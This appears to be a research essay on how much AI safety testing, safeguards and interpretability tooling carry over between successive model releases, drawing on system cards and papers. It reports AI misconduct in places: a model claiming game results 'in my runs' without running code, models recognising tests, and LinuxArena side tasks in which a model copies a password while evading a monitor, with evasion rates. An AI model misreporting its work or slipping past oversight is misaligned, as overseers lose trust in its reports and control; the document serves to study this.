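The attacker Shade's success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% with the older version to 90.93% with the newer one. Opus 5 had not changed, but Gray Swan had trained the newer version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. This is probably the clearest measurement of how much a safeguard's apparent strength depends on the attacker.

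The high figures overstate the danger to customers. Shade practises on the same 40 scenarios it is later tested on, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact setting and risks detection with every attempt. Anthropic regards the newer version as a stress test but will use it as its main coding benchmark from now on, so future results will not be comparable with those from the older attacker.

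The models' ranking also changes. Fable 5.1 is the strongest of the three on the benchmark, but Opus 5 did better against the older Shade. The main reason is that when the cyber filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in these two coding tests went through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in the older test and 2,826 in the newer one, and none of those attacks succeeded.

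This comparison isn't entirely fair to Opus 4.8, because it received only the requests the filter sent it, and those may have been the harder ones. Still, testing the new model's weights alone would have missed the weakness. Attackers have had longer to study the older model, and Gray Swan trained the older version of Shade against earlier Claude models.

Developers can share an automated attacker, but it may fit one company's models better than another's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan used one such attacker, Shade, on a different developer's model, with 85 recorded coding and personal-assistant sessions. The report warns against comparing the result closely with other models' results, partly because Shade had been trained against Claude. A model from another family might look safer because Shade was trained less on that model's weaknesses.

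### Does progress favour attack or defence?

Some of this work might shrink by itself if smarter models were naturally harder to fool. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by having language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and removed the attacking models' refusal training so that those models would cooperate. Stronger models were better attackers, but the success rate of attacks dropped sharply once the target was more able than the attacker.

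The attacker's success rate follows an S-shaped curve as the ability gap between attacker and target changes, with each equal step in the gap multiplying the odds of success by the same factor. For example, if an attacker succeeds half the time against an equally capable target, and the odds halve with each step the target moves ahead, the success rate falls from 50% to 33%, 20% and 11%. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that people will become less effective at attacking future models because human ability stays about the same.

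This is encouraging for new models, but a model that stays in service faces better automated attackers every time somebody releases a stronger model that attackers can use. The developer also needs stronger testers for each new model, because a failed attack by a weak tester proves very little. The developer can use its latest model as the tester, and if it already makes a helpful-only version for other tests, a better attacker may not require much extra labour.

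But tests with human attackers don't show the same benefit from ability. AISI found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness (R² = 0.097) in data from another Gray Swan competition. Dziemian and colleagues also found a weak relationship, and the most vulnerable model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was highly capable. People can keep looking for a model's particular blind spots, while the attacking models in Panfilov's study followed a few set strategies. Even in that study, four early Llama models resisted attacks better than their ability predicted, which the researchers link to heavy safety tuning.

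AISI concludes that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort and money the developer puts into building, testing and deploying it. AISI's experts were still breaking new models within hours in 2026, so it seems safer to budget for this work than to assume that the next model will resist attacks without it.

Research on computing power is also divided. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both use more computing power. The defenders use theirs for adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the study concluded that attackers gain more from additional computing power than defenders do.

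*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a more favourable result for defenders. Its experiments measured how much computing it took to reduce an automated attack's success rate to 10% in models of different sizes. The amount grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. As a share of pretraining computing, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

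The two findings are compatible, because the second study tested every model against an attack of the same strength. Against such an attack, defending a larger model takes a smaller share of the training budget, though the absolute amount still rises. If attackers also use more resources, the defender has to withstand a stronger attack, and that share may stop shrinking.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) finds that elaborate mathematical attacks need much more computing against a larger model, but that size offers little protection against ready-made prompts, which need little computing. Attackers can also avoid some of the computing by developing an attack on a smaller model and then using it on the larger one. Within a single model, the computing needed for a successful attack differed by up to about five times between categories of harm, so a developer that tests only the best-protected category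 could overestimate how well the others are protected.

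## Interpretability tools fitted to one model's internals

Interpretability tools read a model's activations, while refusal tests and attacks rely on what the model writes or does. The meaning of those activations changes with each new training run, so interpretability tools depend more directly on one set of weights than any other safety technique does. The probes that developers use for blocking are a simple kind of interpretability tool. Tools that try to map everything a model represents take far more work to rebuild.

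### Dictionaries and steering vectors

A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because models seem to spread each concept over many numbers and use each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns the activations for a token into a list of "features", and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

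x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activations, f is the strength of each feature and x̂ is the reconstruction. The W and b terms are learned numbers, and σ sets weak features to zero. There are many more features than activations, but only a few features are active at once because training penalises the network for each feature it uses as well as for errors in the reconstruction. In an invented example, the activations for "Paris" are 0.8 of a "French places" feature plus 0.3 of a "capital cities" feature. Researchers call the full set of features a dictionary.

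A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) made a steering vector for each of several languages by subtracting a model's average activations on English text from its average activations on text in that language. Adding the vector made the model answer in that language without any instruction in the prompt to do so.

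If a new model's lists of activations differ in length from the old model's, the old dictionary won't run. It is worse if the lists happen to be the same length, because the dictionary will run and may produce nonsense without any error message.

### What has to be computed again

The first job is collecting activations, which means running billions of tokens through the new model and saving the results. In Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, eight billion tokens' worth took up about 100 tebibytes for one place in one layer of a nine-billion-parameter model. (A layer is one of the steps through which a model processes text.)

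The next step is to train the dictionary. A fairly wide one, with 131,000 features, took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on eight billion tokens takes about 24 hours. Any large developer can therefore afford to train one dictionary, but training hundreds is expensive.

The features then need labels. People can't read through millions of features, so a language model reads passages that activate each one and writes a description. Labels from an old dictionary can't be reused for a newly trained one, because feature 4,017 in one dictionary has no relation to feature 4,017 in another. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that separately trained dictionaries can differ even when the training data is the same.

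Finally, someone has to check the result. One check is to put the reconstructed activations back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. Another is to give a language model a feature's label and have it pick out the passages that activate the feature.

Steering vectors need much less data. Chen and colleagues used 100 pairs of examples per language, so most of the upkeep for each new model is probably testing what the new vector does.

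### Gemma Scope and its successor

Google DeepMind has built large public collections of dictionaries for two generations of Gemma, its family of open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the second collection. That collection's storage and parameter totals come from a DeepMind statement quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*.

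| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered at every layer | Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters | Gemma 3 with 270 million and 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion |
| Models covered in part | Gemma 2 with 27 billion (3 of 46 layers) | None |
| Chat versions | One, at 3 layers | All five sizes |
| Tools that span several layers | None | One kind for all sizes, another for the two smallest |
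| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

Storage grew almost fivefold, mainly because DeepMind covered more of the largest model in the collection. Larger models explain little of the growth, since the largest model in both collections has 27 billion parameters. If DeepMind had also covered the other 43 layers of the old 27-billion-parameter model in 2024, at three places per layer and at least 100 tebibytes per place, that would have added more than 12 pebibytes to the original 20 without a new model.

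The remaining growth comes from extra model sizes, the chat versions and new kinds of tools. Some of the new tools follow a computation across layers, and their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, which is presumably why DeepMind built the kind that spans every layer only for its two smallest models. The published totals don't allow an exact split, but most of the increase seems to come from DeepMind choosing to do more. This isn't scope growth as defined here either, since no newly dangerous ability required it.

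McDougall and colleagues had to rebuild the dictionaries for Gemma 3, but they reused much of the earlier work. They adapted the old training code and kept most of the method, including the learning rate and batch size. They made the chat dictionaries by training the base ones a little further instead of starting again. The 2024 paper has ten authors and the 2025 paper six, which fits the idea that repeating the exercise took fewer people, though author counts don't reliably measure how much work was done.

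According to Google DeepMind (2024), the first collection took about 15% as much computing as training the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Using that much computing for every generation would be a heavy burden. But DeepMind built the collection so that outside researchers could study almost anything, and a safety team that wants to watch for a few behaviours might need tools for only one or two layers.

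### Keeping a dictionary when the model is trained further

This work doesn't have to be redone when a model's weights change only a little. Several groups have used a dictionary made for one model, unaltered, on a modified version of the same model.

Lieberum and colleagues tried their base dictionaries on the chat version of Gemma 2. *DLM-Scope* (2026) did the same with Dream-7B, which writes by filling in masked text rather than producing one word after another. *SAEPO* (2026) tested a dictionary before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) studied pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights to reduce the computing resources needed to run it.

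| Model | Change | Result with the old dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Chat training | Text prediction suffered almost as little as with a dictionary made for the chat model |
| Dream-7B | Instruction training | Nearly the same as a new dictionary at five of six layers, but not at the deepest |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement learning | 94.3 to 97.1% of the 1,000 most active features stayed in the top 1,000 |
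| Gemma 3, 1 billion | Half the weights deleted, by a method called Wanda | Unexplained variation in the activations rose from 1.1 to 2.4% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | Half the weights deleted, smallest first | Unexplained variation rose from 1.1 to 7.7% |

This is good news for point releases that continue from existing weights, but it is less reassuring for safety work because these measures mostly reflect common features. Lieberum and colleagues found that the old dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations somewhat less well than the prediction score suggested. They suspect that chat training adds a few new features that have little effect on predicting the next word. A feature involved in refusing requests could easily be one of them, and a dictionary that misses it would still get a good average score.

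### Moving features to a different model

A model trained from scratch is a harder test. Chen and colleagues looked for a simple translation between two models' activations:

h_new ≈ h_old P + b

They ran the same text through both models and fitted P and b to make the two sides match. Multiplying an old dictionary by the fitted numbers gives a dictionary for the new model. They tried this on pairs of different-sized models within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families.

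The translated dictionary was a poor substitute for a new one. When a dictionary was translated from the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the nine-billion-parameter version, the share of variation left unexplained rose from 21% to 42%. But the translated dictionary was a good starting point for more training. With Pythia, reaching about 90% of variation explained took 30 to 50% less computing than starting from scratch, including the computing used for translation. For small dictionaries, translation used more computing than it saved.

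Simple probes did better. Without retraining, a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia was about as accurate on the 160-million-parameter version as a probe made for that model. The translated steering vectors worked well for some languages and badly for others. They tended to work better for common languages, and results were weaker for instructions about format.

Features related to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features related to meaning tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues think larger models may use their extra capacity for increasingly specific meanings. If so, translation works worst for what only the new model has learned, which is what a safety team most needs to find.

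Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained one dictionary jointly on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. To transfer a steering vector from Llama to Qwen, they found the shared features closest to it in Llama and combined the matching directions in Qwen. A vector that made Llama flatter its users had a very similar effect on Qwen. They showed this by comparing answers, so it's hard to measure how much was lost in the transfer.

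The method was meant mainly to find differences between the models, so it reserved a small part of the dictionary for features that only one model could use. It found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism, though neither was specified in advance. Turning the Qwen feature up or down changed how much that model censored itself.

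Comparing models this way could also reduce the work of retesting, because testers could use a reliable list of changed features to decide which behaviours to check first. For now, the method produces false alarms. In tests on artificial data, it usually produced more of them than the standard version but missed fewer real differences.

### A dictionary that new models can join

Ognev and colleagues went furthest towards a reusable dictionary. They trained one on four models from different developers (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), each with roughly a billion parameters. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four shared one list of features. On average, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in the activations, which is 96.6% of what separate dictionaries explained (83.1%).

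They then froze the list and added new models. When they left out one of the four models and added it afterwards, that model did about 98% as well as it did with its own dictionary. Qwen3.5-2B, which has a substantially different design, reached 97%. A chat version of Llama 3.2 did as well as it did with its own dictionary.

For a new model, the developer still has to collect activations, train an encoder and decoder, and run the old models on the same text to show which features should be active. Reuse therefore mainly saves the work of labelling features and redoing any analysis built on the labels. If collecting activations takes two person-weeks, training takes three and labelling takes five, reusing the labels saves five of the ten person-weeks, a carry-over of 50%. That leaves out the time needed to check that the labels still fit.

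That check matters because few of the labels were clear. When tested on a given model, 10.6% of the shared labels met the researchers' standard for clarity, compared with 4 to 10% of those from the separate dictionaries. Labels that were clear in one model usually made sense in the others too, but the features' effects on what the models wrote were only moderately similar, with a correlation of about 0.5. A developer could reuse a label to help read a new model's activations, but would have to test the feature again before using it to steer the model.

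None of these experiments transferred features between successive frontier models. The largest model in any of the transfers had nine billion parameters. The closest test to a change of generation added a small Qwen3.5 model to a dictionary trained partly on a small Qwen3 model. Ognev and colleagues list larger models and languages other than English as untested. One could reasonably expect some transfer between, say, two consecutive Claude models with similar training data, but the amount is unknown.

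### Internal analyses in system cards

Anthropic's recent system cards show that a developer can repeat an internal analysis within a short release cycle. Anthropic used the same procedure for Mythos 5.1 as for Opus 5, which was released in July. The procedure uses a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in plain language. Its descriptions suggested that Mythos 5.1 was treating a conversation as a graded exercise. Researchers don't have to label a dictionary of features before using the tool, but its descriptions can be wrong. Because the tool works on activations, Anthropic presumably had to train or refit it for the new model.

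The rest of the procedure looks highly reusable. Monitoring software flags worrying transcripts, and a Claude model uses the tool to look for places where the description of the activations differs from what the model being studied wrote. Claude then groups the findings, and people review them. In one case, the model being studied had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version won decisively "in my runs", though it could not run code in that session. The tool described the model's activations at that point as "inventing a narrative" of an experiment.

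All the activations in this analysis came from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, taken before training had finished. The experiments on further training suggest that the tool would probably still have worked on the final weights, but later training may have removed some of these behaviours or introduced others. The internal analysis is therefore less up to date than the harmful-request tests, which used the final snapshot.

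The method also changes over time. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, Anthropic compared the model's internals at different stages of training to track when it began to recognise tests. Readers can't compare that analysis directly with the newer ones, the way they can compare two refusal scores. The comparison is rough even between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, where the procedure stayed the same. Anthropic writes that the problems it found are consistent with those in earlier models, but it doesn't say how often each type of behaviour occurred.

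## What successive releases show was reused and redone

Between 9 June and 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, each with a system card. Many tests appear under the same names in successive cards, and Anthropic often mentions what it changed. Comparing the cards therefore gives a rough measure of how much of a safety programme carries over from one model to the next.

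### A ledger of tests

The ledger compares the card for Fable 5 with the card for its direct successor, Fable 5.1. Each test with a fixed set of tasks counts once. A test is unchanged if Anthropic reports no change to its tasks, settings or scoring, and updated if Anthropic changed any of these, even slightly. It is replaced if a different test now covers its subject, retired if Anthropic stopped running it, and new if the table of contents in June's card lists no such test. Changes that Anthropic introduced with Opus 5 in July count too, because Fable 5.1 inherited them.

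| Area | Unchanged | Updated | Replaced | Retired | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and automated AI research | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyberattacks | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Harmful requests and bias | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agents | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 17 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

These are the tests behind the counts:

| Status | Tests |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Long virology tasks; RNA design; virus-shell prediction; ExploitBench (flaws in Chrome); OSS-Fuzz (flaws in open-source software); Firefox exploits; outside firms' attack tasks; single election prompts; harmful computer tasks |
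| Updated | Virology Capabilities Test; DNA-screening test; Anthropic's capability index; automated attacker on the cyber filter; harmful prompts; harmless prompts; long conversations; child safety; suicide and self-harm; disordered eating; political even-handedness; demographic bias; harmful coding requests; influence campaigns; prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing (three tests) |
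| Replaced | CyberGym; influence-operations conversations; Gray Swan's older prompt-injection benchmark |
| Retired | Automated AI-research tasks |
| New | CoBench; three tests of what the cyber filter blocks; election conversations |

In September, Anthropic was still running 26 of the 30 tests from June. Nine were apparently unchanged and 17 were updated, but eight of those 17 count as updated only because Anthropic briefly mentions "routine evaluation updates", which it doesn't describe. It mentions them for child safety, where it also says it used the same testing protocol. If the updates only corrected a few prompts, those eight tests belong with the unchanged ones, which brings the unchanged total to 17. Anthropic therefore reran between 30% and 57% of June's tests as they were.

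A few other entries are uncertain. The three tests of the cyber filter may have existed in June under another heading. Two of the outside firms reused their Fable 5 tasks to attack Fable 5.1, but Gray Swan's set of vulnerable code and questions may be new.

In the Sonnet 5 card, a model reaches the "high concern" level on the DNA-screening test if it evades every screening method for at least one of ten viruses. In the Fable 5.1 card, it must do so for all ten. Either Anthropic raised the threshold considerably within nine weeks, or it described the threshold wrongly in one of the cards.

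Anthropic left a larger share of its ability tests unchanged than of its conduct tests. Of the 30 tests from June, 12 measure what a model can do, and Anthropic left six of them unchanged. The other 18 measure how the model behaves or how well its safeguards hold, and only three of those stayed the same. Anthropic seems to make frequent small edits to the conduct tests. For example, it appears to update its long-conversation tests one subject at a time, with surveillance in the Sonnet 5 card and influence operations in the Fable 5.1 card. An ability test can stay fixed until it stops being informative, and then Anthropic has to replace it entirely or do without it.

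A count like this weights every change equally. Fixing the reasoning settings in a virology test and retraining an automated attacker each count as one update, though the second must have taken far more work.

### Alignment tests and outside assessors

The ledger leaves out the alignment tests, which check whether a model lies, cheats or resists oversight, because Anthropic reorganised them between June and September. In June, it reported separate tests of the model's decision theory and of how well the model followed its constitution, but in September it reported both only as scores within its broad audit of behaviour.

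That audit is highly reusable. An investigator model turns about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand, into about 4,100 sessions with each model under study. A judge model then scores every session on several dozen measures. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic added measures of attempts to escape a sandbox and of motivated reasoning (bending the evidence towards a convenient conclusion). Adding a measure mostly means writing a description for the judge, but Anthropic also has to score sessions with older models on that measure to compare them with the new one.

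The tally also leaves out assessments by outsiders, because they tend to vary from model to model. There seem to have been fewer for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5. The Fable 5 card has four sections on work by AISI, covering cyber abilities, the strength of the cyber safeguards, alignment, and how easy the model's reasoning is to monitor, while the Fable 5.1 card has none. METR assessed both models. AISI may have tested Fable 5.1 without Anthropic reporting it, or may have considered a point release less urgent.

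### A ledger of safeguards

The safeguards on Fable 5.1 had a similar mixture of fates:

| Safeguard | Status since June | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Redone | New weights needed a new training run |
| Biology and chemistry filter | Updated | Anthropic revised it in August and then kept it for the new release |
| Cyber filter | Updated | Same two-stage design, retuned |
| AI-development filter | Updated | Blocked requests now go to Opus 5 |
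| Distillation filter | Unclear | |
| Site's system prompt | Updated | Another instruction about self-harm |
| Monitor on internal use | Updated | A newer model does the reading |
| Text watermark | New | A European code of practice required it |

Anthropic kept every safeguard that it names in both cards. A safeguard is harder to drop than a test, because somebody has to be confident that the danger has gone or that something else protects against it.

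### Assessing one model on the strength of another

Anthropic did much less testing for Sonnet 5 than for Fable 5, which it had released three weeks earlier. Because Sonnet 5 was a weaker model, Anthropic ran only the five automated biology tests. It held no sessions with biology experts, ran no uplift trials, and did no dedicated red-teaming on chemical weapons. It also skipped the staff survey and the capability index that it uses to judge progress towards automated AI research.

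Instead of doing this work, Anthropic reused earlier conclusions. It had concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, and Sonnet 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research, so the same conclusion had to hold for Sonnet 5. For new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic repeated its conclusion about Opus 4.8, a model of similar ability.

Old tests were also more useful for Sonnet 5, the smaller model. Three of Anthropic's automated AI-research tasks have a threshold that corresponds to 40 hours of human work. Mythos 5 passed two of these thresholds and Sonnet 5 passed none, though it came fairly close on one, speeding up a piece of code 285-fold when the threshold was 300-fold.

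A stronger model's test results can be reused as an upper limit on a weaker model's abilities, but not on its misconduct, since a weaker model can easily behave worse. Sonnet 5 therefore still went through tests of harmful requests, agents, prompt injection and alignment. It wrote significantly more often than earlier models that it might be in a test, which nobody could have predicted from Fable 5's results.

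Even a reduced round of tests needs people to monitor it. In one virology task, outside databases limited how often Sonnet 5 could query them, which made three subtasks impossible. It scored 0.79, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Staff had to decide whether the score reflected the model or the databases, and concluded that the difference didn't matter.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, allows the company to use one risk assessment for more than one model. It requires a published analysis of a new model's risks only if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model the company has already analysed. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, and used Fable 5's risk assessment as a reference point for the new model.

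Whether a model advances the frontier is partly a judgement call, though. In the September version of Anthropic's capability index, Mythos 5 scores 159.5, Opus 5 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 162.0. The 95% intervals are nine to eleven points wide, so the index alone can't reliably rank the three. Anthropic calls Opus 5 its "previous frontier" when presenting these figures, although in July it judged the model no more capable overall than Fable 5. When the answer is unclear, a developer in a hurry would have a reason to choose the one that requires less testing.

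Anthropic also saves work by assuming that its recent models can help with known biological and chemical weapons, and protecting them accordingly. It may then spend less time testing whether a model actually has that ability. Part of the burden moves from testing to running the filters, and part falls on users whose harmless questions the filters block.

### How much of a safety argument survived

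The largest shared assessment is the risk report of August 2026, which covers all of Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight numbered claims. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it checked which of them still held, leaving an unusually direct record of how much of a safety argument carried over to a new model.

Claims 5 to 8 needed no update. Claim 2, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, was as strong as before once Anthropic had run its alignment tests on Mythos 5.1. Claims 3 and 4 also still held, but some of the evidence for them was weaker because staff had used Mythos 5.1 for less time than Mythos 5.

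Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do forbidden things unnoticed), took the most work. One test of this, LinuxArena, gives a model a normal job on a real computer and a harmful side task, such as copying a password, while a second model monitors it for suspicious behavior. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview, a model from April that had held the record.

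Anthropic had meanwhile upgraded the monitor from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. To test whether this offset the newer model's greater ability to avoid detection, the company searched for the instructions that made Mythos Preview most successful against the old monitor. With those instructions, Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected 15% of the time. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 did so 13.9% of the time when it reasoned before acting and 22% when it didn't.

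Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better than Mythos Preview at undermining its oversight. The figures support this for the model with reasoning, but without reasoning, the new model improved slightly more than the upgraded monitor did.

At least half the claims carried over unchanged, and the overall argument still held. But to keep Claim 1, Anthropic had to upgrade a safeguard, repeat an old measurement under new conditions and accept a somewhat less reassuring result. If covert ability keeps rising with each generation, this claim will probably need new work every time.

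### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has also shared assessments between models. When it updated GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it published an addendum to the existing system card rather than a new one. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, applied to new or updated products that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not already addressed by an existing safeguards report. Updates that clearly didn't meet this condition could rely on the earlier work.

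GPT-6 Astra was a large step from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared the two on difficult requests from real use and from human attackers, and reported that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. The comparison required results for both models on the same requests, so at least some of the test material must have been used for two generations.

OpenAI built some of the alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) after training the model, and it revised the card six days after publication to clarify which ones. The timing matters because developers can adjust training in response to a test they already have, and a good result then shows less about how the model behaves elsewhere. A developer that wants evidence from tests built after training for every generation has to keep building new ones, even if the old ones still run well.

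Google DeepMind's rule for Gemini 2.5 Pro let a result below the alert threshold stand until the next scheduled tests, so several releases could share one round of tests. Having more releases between rounds saves more testing, but it also means more models rely on the assumption that the earlier result still applies.

### More releases, more assessments

Anthropic's four releases came 21, 24 and 39 days apart, or one every four weeks on average. Google has released models faster, and Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was its fourth in seven weeks. OpenAI was slower for a time. In September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals.

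At such speeds, a developer can spend less on each release and still spend more each year. Suppose a full assessment takes ten person-months and a reduced one, like Sonnet 5's, takes three. Here is what three release plans would require:

| Plan | Person-months per release | Person-months per year |
|---|---|---|
| One release a quarter, fully assessed | 10 | 40 |
| Four releases a quarter, one of them fully assessed | 4.75 | 76 |
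| Four releases a quarter, all fully assessed | 10 | 160 |

Sharing assessments saves the developer 84 person-months a year compared with assessing every model fully. But the developer still uses nearly twice as many person-months as one that releases one model a quarter. To release four times as many models with the same total work per year, it would have to cut the average work per release by three quarters.

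Frequent releases also leave less time for evidence to build up. Anthropic relies on staff experience to judge automated AI research, and that experience takes weeks to gather, however many testers the company hires. The evidence for two claims in the risk report was weaker for Mythos 5.1 because the model had been used for less time.

Some work doesn't depend on the number of releases. Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a schedule separate from its model releases, and it measures the overall pace of its AI research apart from any single model. If a developer can move more of its assessment onto such a schedule, extra releases will add less work each year. But a report can go out of date before the next one appears. The August report covered models only up to mid-July, and Opus 5 came out nine days later.

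### New safeguards in 2026

Most of the work described so far in this section is upkeep. In 2026, developers also had to expand what their safeguards covered. Fable 5 launched with four new filters, for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development.

Anthropic added the last of these filters because it was concerned that its model could speed up other companies' work on powerful AI without comparable safeguards. The filter covers a narrow set of tasks, such as building pretraining software or designing chips for machine learning. In the original version, Anthropic limited how well the model helped with such requests and hid this from the user. Within two days, it had changed the filter to send blocked requests to an Opus model instead, as the cyber filter does.

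Changing the filter also meant that Anthropic had to rewrite its description of the safeguard, remove a note about how the first version affected the model's alignment, and revise its discussion of whether that version raised concerns for the model's welfare. A new kind of safeguard can create work for several teams within its first week of use.

Not all of the four clearly count as scope growth. Anthropic already had filters for biological weapons, so the biology filter extended an existing protection. The distillation filter protects the company's business as well as the public, so it would not count as a safety measure under a stricter definition.

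OpenAI reached a similar point in September with Astra, its first model to cross the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold (Patience, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI first released Astra to customers in a programme called Daybreak, and planned to add a select group before a broad release. A staged release is also a safeguard that takes work, because someone has to vet the customers and decide when to open the next stage. Patience also reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor for misalignment, which means OpenAI was adding new protections while one of its existing methods was getting weaker.

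The newest domain is cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. This is a clear case of scope growth, since the models' new ability created the need. A filter for this domain may also be hard to build, because a student learning how a cipher works and an attacker trying to break it can ask similar questions.

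Formal thresholds are a poor guide to when work on safeguards begins, because it can start before a model crosses one. Anthropic expanded its biology safeguards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it judged that neither had crossed the next threshold. It also placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers but added protections because the model was getting closer to the upper one.

New protections soon need maintenance. The four filters were new in June. By September, Anthropic had retuned one, revised another and changed where a third sends blocked requests. Fable 5.1 introduced no new filter domain.

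A developer can also avoid some scope growth by not developing a dangerous ability. The newsletter thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* attributes that model's relative weakness in cyberattacks and biology partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. Because the model was weaker in these areas, it needed lighter protection. According to handyai, Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber filter to trigger about 85% less often than Fable 5's, and it dropped the 30-day data retention that it had required for general access to Fable 5.

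### What the cards leave out

The biggest gap in this record of reused and redone work is the lack of labour figures. Anthropic says only that the whole alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew on "many person-days of expert time", which could mean 30 days or 300. Anthropic gives no total for computing either.

The cards are also selective. Before publishing, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked whether the alignment chapter on Mythos 5.1 was fair. Mythos 5 judged the chapter accurate but had reservations about its omissions. For example, staff had grouped a reported sandbox incident with two similar observations that the chapter covers only in general terms. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's permission to describe those two, and that neither was as concerning as the reported incident. A review by the company's own model gives little assurance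 that the chapter is complete, but this one is decent evidence that the card omits some relevant events.

The public version of the August risk report omits many of Anthropic's measures of how fast its AI research is accelerating, because they are sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of those measures Anthropic kept, changed or dropped between models.

A model's card can change after publication. Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 card twice in its first 16 days. One correction withdrew a description of new grading for a test of design skill, because the runs behind the published scores hadn't yet used it. Anyone using the first version to track what was redone would have counted an update that hadn't happened.

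System card page counts are easy to find, but they seem to be an unreliable measure of safety work. *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) puts that card at 150 pages. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (ypyl, 2026) gives 212 pages for Opus 4.6, and Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* gives 319 for Fable 5. The card for Sonnet 5 has about 145 pages, and the one for Fable 5.1 has about 210. If page counts tracked safety work, the work would have more than doubled in about seven months between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5, then fallen by a third between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

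A card's length depends heavily on how much its authors choose to print. In June, Anthropic described in detail five cases in which Mythos 5 fell short of a human researcher. In September, it again collected and examined such cases for Mythos 5.1, but it published a shorter card and quoted none of them.

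## Spending, staff and the effect of automation

System cards contain almost no figures for money or labour, but a company must disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US financial regulator on 26 October, ahead of its share offering in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year and took in $16.286 billion in revenue. The spending total doesn't show how much computing went into safety, or how much of that went into fitting old safeguards to new models.

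Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay for safety because it wants to look like a normal business. If he is right, the prospectus may be a poor guide to the company's safety budget.

### Two percentages from 2026

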